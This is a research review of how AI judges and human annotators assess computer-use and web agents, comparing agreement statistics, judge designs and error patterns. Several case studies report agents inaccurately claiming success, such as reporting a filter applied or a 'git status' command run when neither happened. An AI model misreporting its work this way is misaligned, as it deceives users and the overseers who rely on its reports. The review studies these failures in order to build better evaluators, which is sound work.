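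The annotators' agreement with the Universal Verifier rose from a kappa of 0.39 in the blind stage to 0.63 once they had seen its reasoning. Using the later labels as the gold standard would make the verifier look much better, partly because its reasoning had influenced those labels. Developers can reduce this problem by using one model to assist the annotators and testing a different one, although the two models may make the same mistakes.

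Rosset and colleagues also had an expert re-read 30 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench that the original annotators had all marked as successes. The expert marked eight of them as failures under the team's own guidelines. In one, the user asked for the item on a page whose image was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened an item with a phone screenshot.

The 27% is the share of accepted runs that failed, which corresponds to a precision of 73%, though the team call it a false positive rate. With only 30 runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The runs were also judged by a single reader using different rules, so reasonable people may disagree about some of the eight failures. The original annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time, which shows that they applied their own rules consistently, but a second team with other rules may still reject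 many of the runs they accepted.

### Why agreement varies

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports much higher agreement. The study tests whether agents can recover from their own mistakes in long tasks that span several programs. Ten graduate students in AI labelled the runs, and a second person independently labelled a 30% sample for three of the agents.

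| Study | Question for the annotators | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 83.3% | α about 0.66 by the ordinary formula |
| Rosset and colleagues, blind stage | Would a reasonable user consider the task done? | about 79% | κ = 0.57 |
| Hu and colleagues | Did the run meet every item on the rubric? | 89.2% to 98.6% | κ = 0.77 to 0.88 |

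The labelling rules probably explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues' annotators mark each item on a written rubric as passed or failed, and a run succeeds only if it passes every item, so they don't have to decide which details matter. Rosset and colleagues' annotators also had a list of criteria, but they still had to judge what a reasonable user would forgive. They agreed even less about whether the agent had worked well (kappa 0.45) than about whether it had succeeded.

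Hu and colleagues' tasks run on a prepared computer with known records, so an annotator can look up the right bank charge or tax figure. On a live website, the only evidence of a price or an opening time may be a screenshot taken as the agent scrolled past it.

The share of successes also affects the result, even if the annotators are equally careful. OpenCUA-72B, one of the agents in Hu and colleagues' study, completes only about 5% of the tasks. If two annotators each passed a random 5% of its runs, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Their actual agreement was 98.6%, the highest of the three agents, but much of that is agreement about obvious failures:

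κ = (0.986 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.85

This is close to the 0.86 that Hu and colleagues report. For another agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the annotators agreed slightly less often (97.7%) but had a higher kappa (0.88), because that agent succeeds more often, which lowers the agreement expected by chance.

The same effect explains why the annotators' kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 in the two-stage study after they saw the judge's reasoning, even though they disagreed with each other on fewer runs (18, down from 22 in the blind stage). They had changed many successes to failures, so successes became rarer and chance agreement rose. Anyone comparing kappas across studies should therefore also look at the raw agreement and the share of successes.

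Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent annotators. They report that reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of success because they could not resolve their doubts about them. The recordings showed people, not AI agents, trying to carry out instructions they had written themselves.

### Asking users to judge their own tasks

Perhaps ordinary users can do some of the labelling if expert annotators are scarce. *COMPUTER AGENT ARENA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built on this idea. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and types a task. Two anonymous agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user then watches both recordings, marks whether each agent did the task correctly and says which was better.

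This has an advantage over expert labelling because the person who judges the run also wrote the instruction and knows what it meant. It also lets people judge tasks that nobody has written a script for. The preset desktops offer over 600 starting points, and users can add their own files or open other websites.

Although the Arena is a public website, most of its users were paid. Of the 1,058 users, 821 were workers from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for studies, and 237 came on their own. Together they cast 3,418 votes. Wang and colleagues removed duplicate instructions, off-topic requests such as maths problems, and the results of very weak agents, which left 2,201 votes. They also gave 100 runs to three annotators each and found respectable agreement, with an alpha of 0.78 for correctness and 0.72 for preference, but each vote in the main data comes from one person.

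The website turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β and estimates the probability that agent A beats agent B as

P(A beats B) = exp(β_A) / (exp(β_A) + exp(β_B))

It then converts the strengths to Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4 came first of 12 agents with 1167, and OpenAI's Operator came fourth with 1064. The 103-point gap means that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time.

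Wang and colleagues emphasize how much this ranking differs from OSWorld's. The clearest case is CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as use the screen. It had scored 60.1% on the repaired OSWorld, a record at the time, but came fifth in the Arena, where users marked 41.8% of its runs as correct. It had only 110 votes, so its exact position is uncertain. But among the five agents that Wang and colleagues compare on both lists, Claude Sonnet 4 is first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last on each, and only the order of the other three changes.

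Some of the difference comes from the tasks. People in the Arena write short, vague requests, averaging about 17 words, and many have no single right answer. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of these tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in the two groups. CoAct-1 did reasonably well on technical work, but on everyday tasks it often used code when clicking would have worked better.

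The users also judged the agents on different criteria from the scripts. Correctness influenced their votes most, and they did not consistently prefer faster or shorter runs. But they sometimes preferred an agent that had failed if it had understood the request, made progress or tried to fix its mistakes. They also tended to favour agents that asked one or two questions over those that asked none or many. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was correct slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4 (52.3% to 52.0%) but ranked below it.

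The users also saw only the screen, so when one of CoAct-1's code tools failed in the background, the recording often showed only that nothing useful had happened.

The Arena's main limitation for training is its size. Each vote covers two runs, so 2,201 votes provide verdicts on about 4,400 runs, less than a tenth of the 51,200 that the modest training run needs.

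## The first model judges, from WebVoyager to AgentRewardBench

By early 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, could read screenshots well enough for researchers to try it as a judge. Over the next 15 months, several groups built judges for web and phone agents. By April 2025, one group had collected enough expert labels to show how often these judges were wrong.

### WebVoyager: screenshots and the agent's answer

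*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a web agent and 643 tasks for it on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that the researchers could list in full, so scripts would have been able to check few of them. The researchers instead gave GPT-4V the instruction, the agent's final answer and screenshots from the run, and asked it whether the agent had completed the task.

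To test this judge, three people labelled the same 300 runs and then settled their differences. GPT-4V's agreement with the settled labels rose with the number of screenshots it received:

| Screenshots | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Success rate according to GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 75.3% | 0.51 | 47.7% |
| Last two | 79.7% | 0.59 | 55.3% |
| Last three | 81.3% | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 58.3% |

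Before they discussed the runs, the three annotators also had a kappa of 0.70 among themselves (Fleiss's version, which allows more than two raters). WebVoyager concluded that GPT-4V agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because two annotators who both make mistakes will usually agree less with each other than with the right answer. A kappa of 0.70 against a settled label is therefore a weaker result than 0.70 between two individuals.

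The scores also depended on which model did the judging. WebVoyager tested its agent on GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and used the same three models to judge all the runs. Each judge gave its highest success rate to the agent that ran on the same model. GPT-4o was more lenient than GPT-4V, passing 63.0% of the GPT-4V agent's runs, while GPT-4V passed 57.1%.

One rule in the judge's prompt is a likely source of false successes. Under this rule, the judge should trust the screenshots if they contradict the agent's answer, but believe the answer if it contains something the screenshots don't show. Believing the answer makes some sense, since the agent may have read a detail that no screenshot captured, but it also lets through details the agent invented.

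### Using verdicts to improve agents

Three months later, *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a judge's verdicts could improve agents. The judge received the instruction, the list of actions and usually only the last screenshot, because early tests had found no benefit from including earlier ones.

In one version, GPT-4V looked at the screenshot and decided whether the agent had succeeded. In another, a smaller vision model described the screenshot and a text-only model decided from the description. The researchers withheld the instruction from the vision model because, when given it, the model tended to report things that would have been relevant to the task but weren't on the screen.

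They compared the verdicts with the scripts of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of common kinds of website, and with human verdicts on 120 Android tasks:

| Judge | Web, agreement with scripts | Android, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Description + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Description + Mixtral (an open model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |

The agent completed only about 15% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with the scripts about 85% of the time, more often than any of these three judges.

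The judge's effect on agents is better evidence. Whenever the judge rejected an attempt, Pan and colleagues prompted the WebArena agent to reflect on what went wrong and try again. With GPT-4V as the judge and up to three rounds of this, the success rate rose from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. Wrong rejections seemed to do more harm than wrong acceptances. An agent that had to repeat a successful attempt nearly always failed the next time, whereas a wrong acceptance only meant that it didn't get another try.

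Pan and colleagues also used a judge to filter training data. They collected 737 runs on 80 iPhone tasks, had the judge rate each step, and trained the agent only on steps that completed the task or made progress. The agent's successes on 52 test tasks rose from 8 to 14, compared with 11 when it was trained on all the steps. In a larger Android experiment, successes on 96 tasks rose from 15 to 26 with the filter and to about 19 without it. Filtering therefore accounted for about half of the iPhone gain, or three tasks, and about two thirds of the Android gain.

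### What WebJudge was built to fix

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager's tasks. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025; not the group that built EvoCUA) suspected these scores were too high. They wrote or adapted 300 tasks on 136 websites and had people grade six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four each completed about 30%.

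This is partly because WebVoyager's tasks were easy. An agent that could only search Google and open a result solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks. The judge was also unreliable. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with people on only 73.9% of the new runs, and Xue and colleagues traced the disagreements to two main faults.

WebVoyager's judge trusted the agent's final answer, which could be wrong. In one task, the user wanted to see Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request. The judge also received every screenshot, which overloaded it on long runs. Operator often produced more than 100. Pan and colleagues' judge saw only the final screenshot, which leaves out most of what happened. Both judges agreed with people less and less as Operator's runs got longer.

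Xue and colleagues' own judge, WebJudge, works in three steps.

1. A model extracts the key points from the instruction. If the user wants used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price, then the make, the years and the sorting are all key points.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score at least 3.
3. The model decides from the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

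Operator failed this Mercedes task because it set the years to 2001–2012. The final list of cars may well look right, but a screenshot of the filter would show the mistake. Under WebJudge's prompt, a range that is too wide or too narrow counts as a failure.

WebJudge doesn't use the agent's final answer, so an invented claim there can't affect its verdict. But it can also miss the failure when an agent reaches the right page and then gives the user the wrong information.

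With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of the runs. The original WebVoyager study reported a similar 85.3%, but on different runs. On the runs used to test WebJudge, WebVoyager's judge reached only 78.7% with o4-mini and Pan and colleagues' reached 79.5%, so WebJudge's method helped even with the model held constant. WebJudge overestimated the success rate of all six agents with GPT-4o and underestimated all six with o4-mini, so the direction of its errors still depended on the model. When Rosset and colleagues re-measured the WebVoyager and WebJudge evaluators with GPT-5.2 in 2026, both wrongly accepted fewer runs than before but wrongly rejected more.

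WebJudge's second step needs a model call for every screenshot, which makes long runs expensive to judge. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to do that step, leaving two calls to a large model per run, however long the run is. Agreement rose slightly, to 87.0%. The small model's training data included runs from three of the six agents, but the improvement also held for the other three.

### AgentRewardBench: lenient judges and strict scripts

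In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judges, including versions of Pan and colleagues' design, on a much wider range of web tasks. They collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, using 351 tasks from five benchmarks, and had six researchers who work on web agents label the runs.

The most precise model judge, GPT-4o with a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the successful runs, compared with 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge. In one case, the user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, and the agent correctly named Acadia in a full sentence. The script marked the run as a failure because it accepted only the words "Acadia National Park."

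So the judges accepted too many runs and the scripts too few. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes that each method reports for every 100 real ones:

| Method | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 36 | 119 |
| Scripts | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 48 | 10 | 58 |

The last row comes from Xue and colleagues, who ran WebJudge on the same collection. WebJudge's precision was 82.0%, close to that of the scripts, but it missed even more of the real successes.

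Neither the scripts nor the judge reliably ranks agents. On WebArena, experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's runs and 33.3% of those by an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. But the scripts and the GPT-4o judge both ranked the Qwen agent higher.

Rosset and colleagues' re-reading showed that the expert labels are also imperfect, so some of the scripts' apparent mistakes may have been correct rejections. If so, the scripts are somewhat better than they appear here, and the judges' precision is somewhat lower.

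Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's claims. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened a product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without screenshots accepted this. In another task, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then reported success, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges also missed parts of the instruction. One accepted a run in which the agent only put a box of cereal in the shopping cart, although the user had asked it to buy the cereal.

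Lù and colleagues also varied the information given to a judge based on GPT-4o mini. With only the agent's actions and reasoning, the judge had a precision of 60.7%. Adding a screenshot of the final page raised this to 64.5%. This suggests that the judge got most of its information from the agent's own account.

### What 70% precision does to training data

If a developer trains a new agent on 1,000 runs that such a judge accepted, about 300 of them will be failures, and the agent will learn, for instance, to stop at the shopping cart.

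That figure holds for AgentRewardBench, where roughly a quarter of the runs succeeded. If an agent succeeded on 10% of its attempts, more than half of the runs the GPT-4o judge accepted would be failures. For this reason, *OS-Themis* (2026) recommends reducing false positives, especially early in training and on hard tasks.

Lù and colleagues think such low precision severely limits how useful judges are for training. Pan and colleagues' agents improved even when trained on unfiltered runs, which suggests that training can still work despite it. A failed run can still contain many good steps. But if a judge consistently misses one kind of mistake, that mistake will stay in the training data, and adding more data won't remove it.

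Newer judges have exceeded 70% precision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports precision of 77–89% for a group of recent language models on 292 AgentRewardBench runs. But their recall was only 35–65%, so even the judges that were better at avoiding false successes rejected a large share of the successful runs.

### How developers use verdicts now

Some developers still score agents with WebVoyager's method. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, since GPT-4V is no longer current. In 2024, GPT-4o scored the same runs about six points higher than GPT-4V did, so part of any improvement over older scores could come from the new judge.

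Other papers use judges to check training data. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) bases its judge on AgentRewardBench's and adds hints, when available, about what a successful result should contain.

Judges also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) builds its reward model on WebJudge, on the grounds that checking the machine's state for every task is infeasible. *ZeroGUI* (2025) found that false positives harm this kind of training more than false negatives do, the reverse of what Pan and colleagues saw when agents retried tasks. Its method queries the judge several times and gives a reward only if most of the verdicts are positive, or all of them in a stricter version. This removes some random errors, but not mistakes the judge makes every time. *OS-Themis* points out that a judge can also be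 too strict, because an agent that rarely gets a reward learns slowly.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) measured the judge's two error rates separately on macOS, Windows and Linux, then used them to adjust the rewards. Like the correction for success rates, this adjustment works only on average.

### Behavior Judge: choosing the best of several runs

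A judge can also help after training, when the agent is doing a task for a user. The same agent often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, so a developer can run it several times and use a judge to pick one result. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Behavior Judge for this purpose.

Each attempt starts from an identical copy of the machine. For every step, a model receives the screenshots from before and after the action and writes down what changed. If the agent clicked, the software marks the spot and supplies an enlarged view of it, which helps the model notice when, for example, a click on "Save" did nothing. The list of changes, together with the first and last screenshots, forms a "behavior narrative." A judge then reads the narratives of all the attempts at once and picks the best.

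On OSWorld, their agent with GPT-5 averaged a 62.6% success rate with a single attempt. Choosing among ten attempts raised this to 69.9%. Choosing among five attempts each from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6%, a record at the time and just above the human score of 72.36%. With three attempts, the method also raised the score from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks, and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

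Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that the gain depends on comparing attempts. They adapted WebJudge to score each attempt separately from 1 to 5, then chose the one with the highest score. With ten attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini, this gave 50.4%, barely better than the 49.8% for a single attempt, while Behavior Judge reached 60.2%. The test is somewhat unfair to WebJudge, because a five-point scale produces many ties among ten attempts and they broke ties at random. But a version that compared the attempts using only screenshots reached 56.0%, so both the comparison and the narratives seem to help.

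For 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the ten GPT-5 attempts passed OSWorld's script and others failed. On these tasks, Behavior Judge picked a passing attempt 78.4% of the time. Always picking a passing attempt when there was one would have raised the overall score on all 361 tasks to about 79%, and Behavior Judge achieved a little under half of that possible gain over picking at random. The researchers inspected the 35 choices that the scripts had failed and decided that most were correct and the scripts too strict, which raises Behavior Judge's success rate on the 159 tasks to 92.8%. They report no similar check of the choices that the scripts had passed, some of which may have been wrong.

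They attribute 12 of the choices to real errors. In eight, the narrative was wrong, for example because the model missed a minus sign. In the other four, the judge preferred an attempt with many visible steps to one where the agent did the work in a single piece of code.

Most of the expense comes from running the agent ten times, at 72 cents per attempt. Choosing among the ten attempts adds only about three cents. The attempts must also not affect each other. That is easy to arrange on a test machine, but ten attempts to send an email from a real account could send ten emails.

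*CLIFT* (2026) compares a web agent's attempts more cautiously, keeping the first unless a majority of several verdicts favour a later one. Like Behavior Judge, it returns one of the attempts even if they all failed, so to find out whether the task was done, a developer still needs a judge that can assess a single run.

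## OSReward: 27 model judges on four platforms

Sun and colleagues tested how well 27 general-purpose models can judge single runs, using OSReward's 1,019 human-labelled runs from websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. The judges included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ByteDance, and open models from the Qwen, Kimi and Intern families. The best judges were right about nine times in ten, but they did much worse on failed runs that looked successful.

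### What the judges received

Every judge received a single request containing the instruction, the text of all the agent's actions and reasoning, and the last five screenshots. A red circle marked where the agent had clicked. The judges had no tools, so they couldn't retrieve an earlier screenshot or open a file. Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable next word, to keep chance out of the main results. They left out models trained specifically to judge computer use, because those need input in their own formats.

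All 27 judges worked from the same prompt. It includes a warning that the agent's history may wrongly claim success or failure, and that an action listed there may not have worked. Four rules then settle common borderline cases:

- If the user asked for an answer, the agent must state it explicitly at the end. For other tasks, reaching the right page or state is enough.
- Facts in the answer must come from the machine. A correct answer fails if the agent seems to have guessed it or relied on memory.
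- If a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a network failure blocks the task for good, the run fails, even if the agent behaved sensibly.
- Detours, loops and mistakes along the way don't matter if the final result is right.

The annotators applied the same rule about guessed answers.

### The full set and the hard set

The table shows six of the judges, with all figures in percent. The last row is an imaginary judge that rejects every run.

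| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Hard set: accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 | 53.8 |
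| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| Always "fail" | 56.8 | 0 | 100 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first on the full set, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is only about two runs. The older Claude Opus 4.6 is slightly ahead of both on balanced accuracy. The larger open models are only about four points behind the leaders, while the small open models rank lowest.

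Sun and colleagues describe roughly 90% accuracy as a common working bar for a model whose verdicts will train an agent, but they don't derive it from a training experiment. A judge that nearly meets this bar can still supply poor training data. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 judges them with the recalls in the table. It would correctly accept 18.2% of all runs (0.20 × 0.911) and wrongly accept 8.9% (0.80 × 0.111), so about a third of the accepted runs would be failures.

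The hard set consists of 284 of the 1,019 runs, mostly ones on which the human annotators had disagreed. Sun and colleagues chose many failures, about 70% of the total, to test how readily judges accept failed runs whose records look like those of completed tasks. The average judge scored 52%.

The recalls imply that the hard set contains 86 successes and 198 failures. A judge that always answered "fail" without looking at the run would therefore be right 198 times, or 69.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was also right 198 times, on 60 of the successes and 138 of the failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on successes and on failures, is 69.7%, compared with 50% for the judge that always answers "fail".

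Scoring by balanced accuracy also changes the order of the other judges. GPT-5.2 has higher accuracy on the hard set than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (63.0% to 59.2%) because it rejects most runs, including 70% of the successful ones. Its balanced accuracy is 14 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

Balanced accuracy is limited because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores slightly higher on it than GPT-5.5, but it accepts more than half of the hard failures, while GPT-5.5 accepts about a third. A developer who wants to keep failures out of the training data would probably choose GPT-5.5. Small differences in score on this set also mean little, because a score near 70% on 284 runs has a margin of error of about five points.

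Scores drop from the full set mainly because these failures are much harder to recognise. The higher share of failures explains little of the drop. If GPT-4o had kept its full-set recalls, it would have scored 77% on a 30/70 mix, but it scored 39%.

On the remaining 735 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, were each right about 97% of the time, calculated by subtracting the hard runs from the totals. Almost all of the nine-point gap between them on the full set therefore comes from the hard runs. A benchmark with fewer deceptive failures would have made GPT-4o look nearly as good as Claude Opus 4.8. A better judge helps a developer more when their own agent produces more of these failures.

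### Most judges are too lenient

On average, the 27 judges wrongly accepted 23% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 7% of the successful ones. Sun and colleagues found that wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. OSReward has more failed runs than successful ones, so even an unbiased judge would make slightly more wrong acceptances, but the average rates also show that the judges are lenient.

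The researchers had a model sort the wrong verdicts by cause and then checked its labels by hand. In two thirds of all the errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent had left incomplete. Judges also accepted runs where the agent had acted on the wrong target, and runs where an error partway through left no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing account. In most wrong rejections, the judge penalised an unexpected route, treated a detour as failure, or refused to accept a result that wasn't visible in the last screens.

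Sun and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks is every judge's most common error and accounts for at least 48% of its mistakes. Their own figures rule this out for GPT-5.2. Its recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures, so wrong acceptances of all kinds make up 27% of its errors. GPT-5.2 is therefore an exception to the usual bias toward leniency.

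The same bias appears in robotics. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, concludes that wherever studies report the direction of learned judges' errors, the judges tend to accept failures rather than reject successes. In one robot benchmark, a vision-language model accepted 61 of 101 failed runs.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) describes a judge for computer-use agents that does much better. It scores each run, and its developers accept runs that score 0.75 or more. Three annotators who couldn't see the scores reviewed 480 accepted runs from 16 applications and considered 475 full successes and the other five partial successes. They also found 25 full successes among 480 rejected runs, so this judge is slightly too strict. The tasks differ from OSReward's, so we can't tell from these figures how the judge would do on OSReward's hard set. They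 do show that a judge can avoid being lenient and have very high precision on the accepted runs, which are the ones its developers need.

### A command that never ran

In one OSReward case study, the task required the agent to run "git status", which lists the changed files in a software project. The agent's account implies that it did, but neither the command nor any output from it appears in the terminal. Humans labelled the run a failure, while Sun and colleagues list it among the runs that several judges accepted.

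Nothing on the screen in this run looks wrong, and an ordinary terminal window appears where the reader would expect one. To reject the run, a judge has to notice that the command from the instruction is missing from the screenshots and give its absence more weight than the agent's account. The prompt's warning about false claims evidently didn't make the judges do this. A method like WebJudge's, which first lists the key points of the instruction, might have helped by making the command a separate item to check.

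Other cases depend on small visual details. In one, the agent had to apply a fade-out over ten seconds of a recording in Audacity, an audio editor. The actions and the export look right, but only the shape of the waveform shows whether the fade is correct. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to insert images into a drawing, then saved the file, which made an obviously incorrect document look finished.

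### Which evidence changes the verdict

Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the input at a time and ran the judges again to find out which parts matter. A verdict is "flipped" if it differs from the judge's verdict in the main test.

| Change | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all actions and reasoning | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the reasoning | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
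| Show the last three screenshots, or the first and the last two | less than half a point | 5–7% |
| Remove the red click marker | no loss | 5–7% |
| Same input, random sampling | almost none | 6–9% |

In the last row, the model sometimes picks a less probable next word (a "temperature" of 0.7), so its answers can differ between attempts. Changing the screenshots flips about as many verdicts as this random variation does. The researchers also tested each of five judges with different numbers of final screenshots, from one to sixteen. Accuracy varied by two or three points, with no trend.

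The text makes a much larger difference. Without it, accuracy on websites fell by several times the average drop, probably because the agent's typed searches and form entries show what it was trying to do and often don't appear in the last few screenshots.

How often each change helped can also be worked out from the table's two columns, because every flip either breaks a correct verdict or fixes a wrong one. Removing all the text flipped 22.7% of verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so it must have broken about 15% and fixed about 8%. Removing only the reasoning broke about 6.7% and fixed about 4.9%. Random variation breaks roughly 3% to 4.5% of verdicts and fixes a similar share, so some of those fixes are noise. Still, the agent's reasoning seems to have misled the judges almost as often as it helped them.

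### Do judges simply believe the agent?

Sun and colleagues argue that judges follow the agent's account more than the screen, and that this is why judges accept failed runs with confident endings. The first claim has better support than the second.

The types of failure fit the explanation well. On the hard set, judges caught planning mistakes more often than mistakes in reading the screen or carrying out an action. Planning mistakes are usually visible in the agent's text. If the agent misreads a number on the screen, it will confidently report the wrong number, and only the screenshot can show the mistake.

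But the test of text against images was uneven, because one condition removed all the text while every reported condition kept at least one screenshot. The last screenshot may contain most of the useful visual evidence, in which case adding four more would change little even for a judge that studied the images carefully. The text also covers far more of the run. In a run of 100 steps, it describes every step, while the five screenshots show only the end, so a careful person with the same material would also have to rely heavily on the text.

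Only part of the text is the agent's own account of what it did. The list of actions is closer to a log of what the agent clicked and typed, which is sensible evidence for a judge to use. It also seems to matter more than the reasoning, since removing the reasoning alone lowered the score by only 1.8 points.

If judges miss failures because they believe the agent, removing its reasoning should raise fail recall, the share of failures they reject. Fail recall would be a better test than accuracy, which Sun and colleagues report. Accuracy could fall slightly even if fail recall rose, because the judges might also recognise fewer successes.

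*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) comes closer to this test, with agents that work through programming interfaces instead of a screen. It measures how well judges distinguish genuine successes from false ones using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random genuine success above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a set of customer-service tasks, the best result from five judge models with various prompts was 0.64. That result came with the agent's closing message removed, so removing the claim of success did not solve the problem. Giving the judges the full correct specification of the task didn't help either.

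The judges also failed on a second set of tasks, in which the agents never write a closing message. The study attributes these failures to judges treating a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of completion, even when none of the actions changed the data the user wanted changed.

That suggests judges have a broader tendency to accept records that look complete without searching them for missing steps. A confident closing message makes a record look complete, but so does a lot of relevant activity. This tendency would also explain why judges are lenient about robots, where there is often no written claim of success. If this is right, developers can't fix the bias just by deleting the agent's last message. Sun and colleagues suggest prompting judges to verify completion explicitly, though they didn't test it. Their prompt already contains a general warning, so an effective prompt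 would probably have to require evidence for each part of the instruction.

### Asking again, thinking longer and voting

A flip rate of 6% to 9% hardly affects a benchmark score, but it matters more in reinforcement learning. In the modest training run described earlier, which used 51,200 verdicts, rerunning the judge with random sampling would change between about 3,100 and 4,600 of the rewards. GPT-5.5 flipped least often of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested for this, but the judge that flipped most did so only about one and a half times as often.

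Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested a judge on text-based customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's check of the final database on only 56.2% of the runs.

Giving the judge more time to reason helps a little, mostly for weak models. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 2.8 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4, to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both reached 90% with more reasoning than the main test allowed, so 89.7% isn't a firm upper limit for these models.

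Sun and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about one point. This is surprising at first, because three judges that were each right 90% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would produce a much better vote. If e is the chance that one judge is wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

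With e at 0.104, that is 3%, so the vote would be right 97% of the time.

The judges' errors are correlated, however. The top judges agree with a kappa of about 0.71, which, given how often they accept runs, means that two of them disagree on about 14% of runs. Each is wrong on slightly more than 10%. Because verdicts are yes or no, two judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so both must be wrong on about 3% of runs, roughly three times as often as if their errors were unrelated. Two wrong judges can decide a vote of three, and there are three possible pairs, so the majority can be wrong on up to about 10% of runs.

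Judges tend to get the same difficult runs wrong, even when they come from different companies. Pairs of models from the same family had an average kappa of 0.73, and pairs from different families had 0.71.

At least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the runs, but some of that 99% comes from mixing lenient judges with strict ones. OSReward's pool includes very lenient judges, such as Qwen3-VL-30B, which accepted 99.8% of the successes, and a strict judge, GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues take the figure as a sign that the pool contains useful information, if someone could tell which judge to believe on each run. It is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because a pool of one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would contain the right verdict on every run, and nobody could learn anything from it.

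A stricter vote is more useful when the developer can discard runs. *CUARewardBench* requires unanimous verdicts from judges with different prompts, and reports a precision of 89.8% and a negative predictive value of 93.3%. Sun and colleagues also kept only runs with high agreement when they collected training data for their own judges. Unanimity is less useful for scoring a benchmark, because every run needs a verdict, and it doesn't catch mistakes that all the judges make.

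### Platforms

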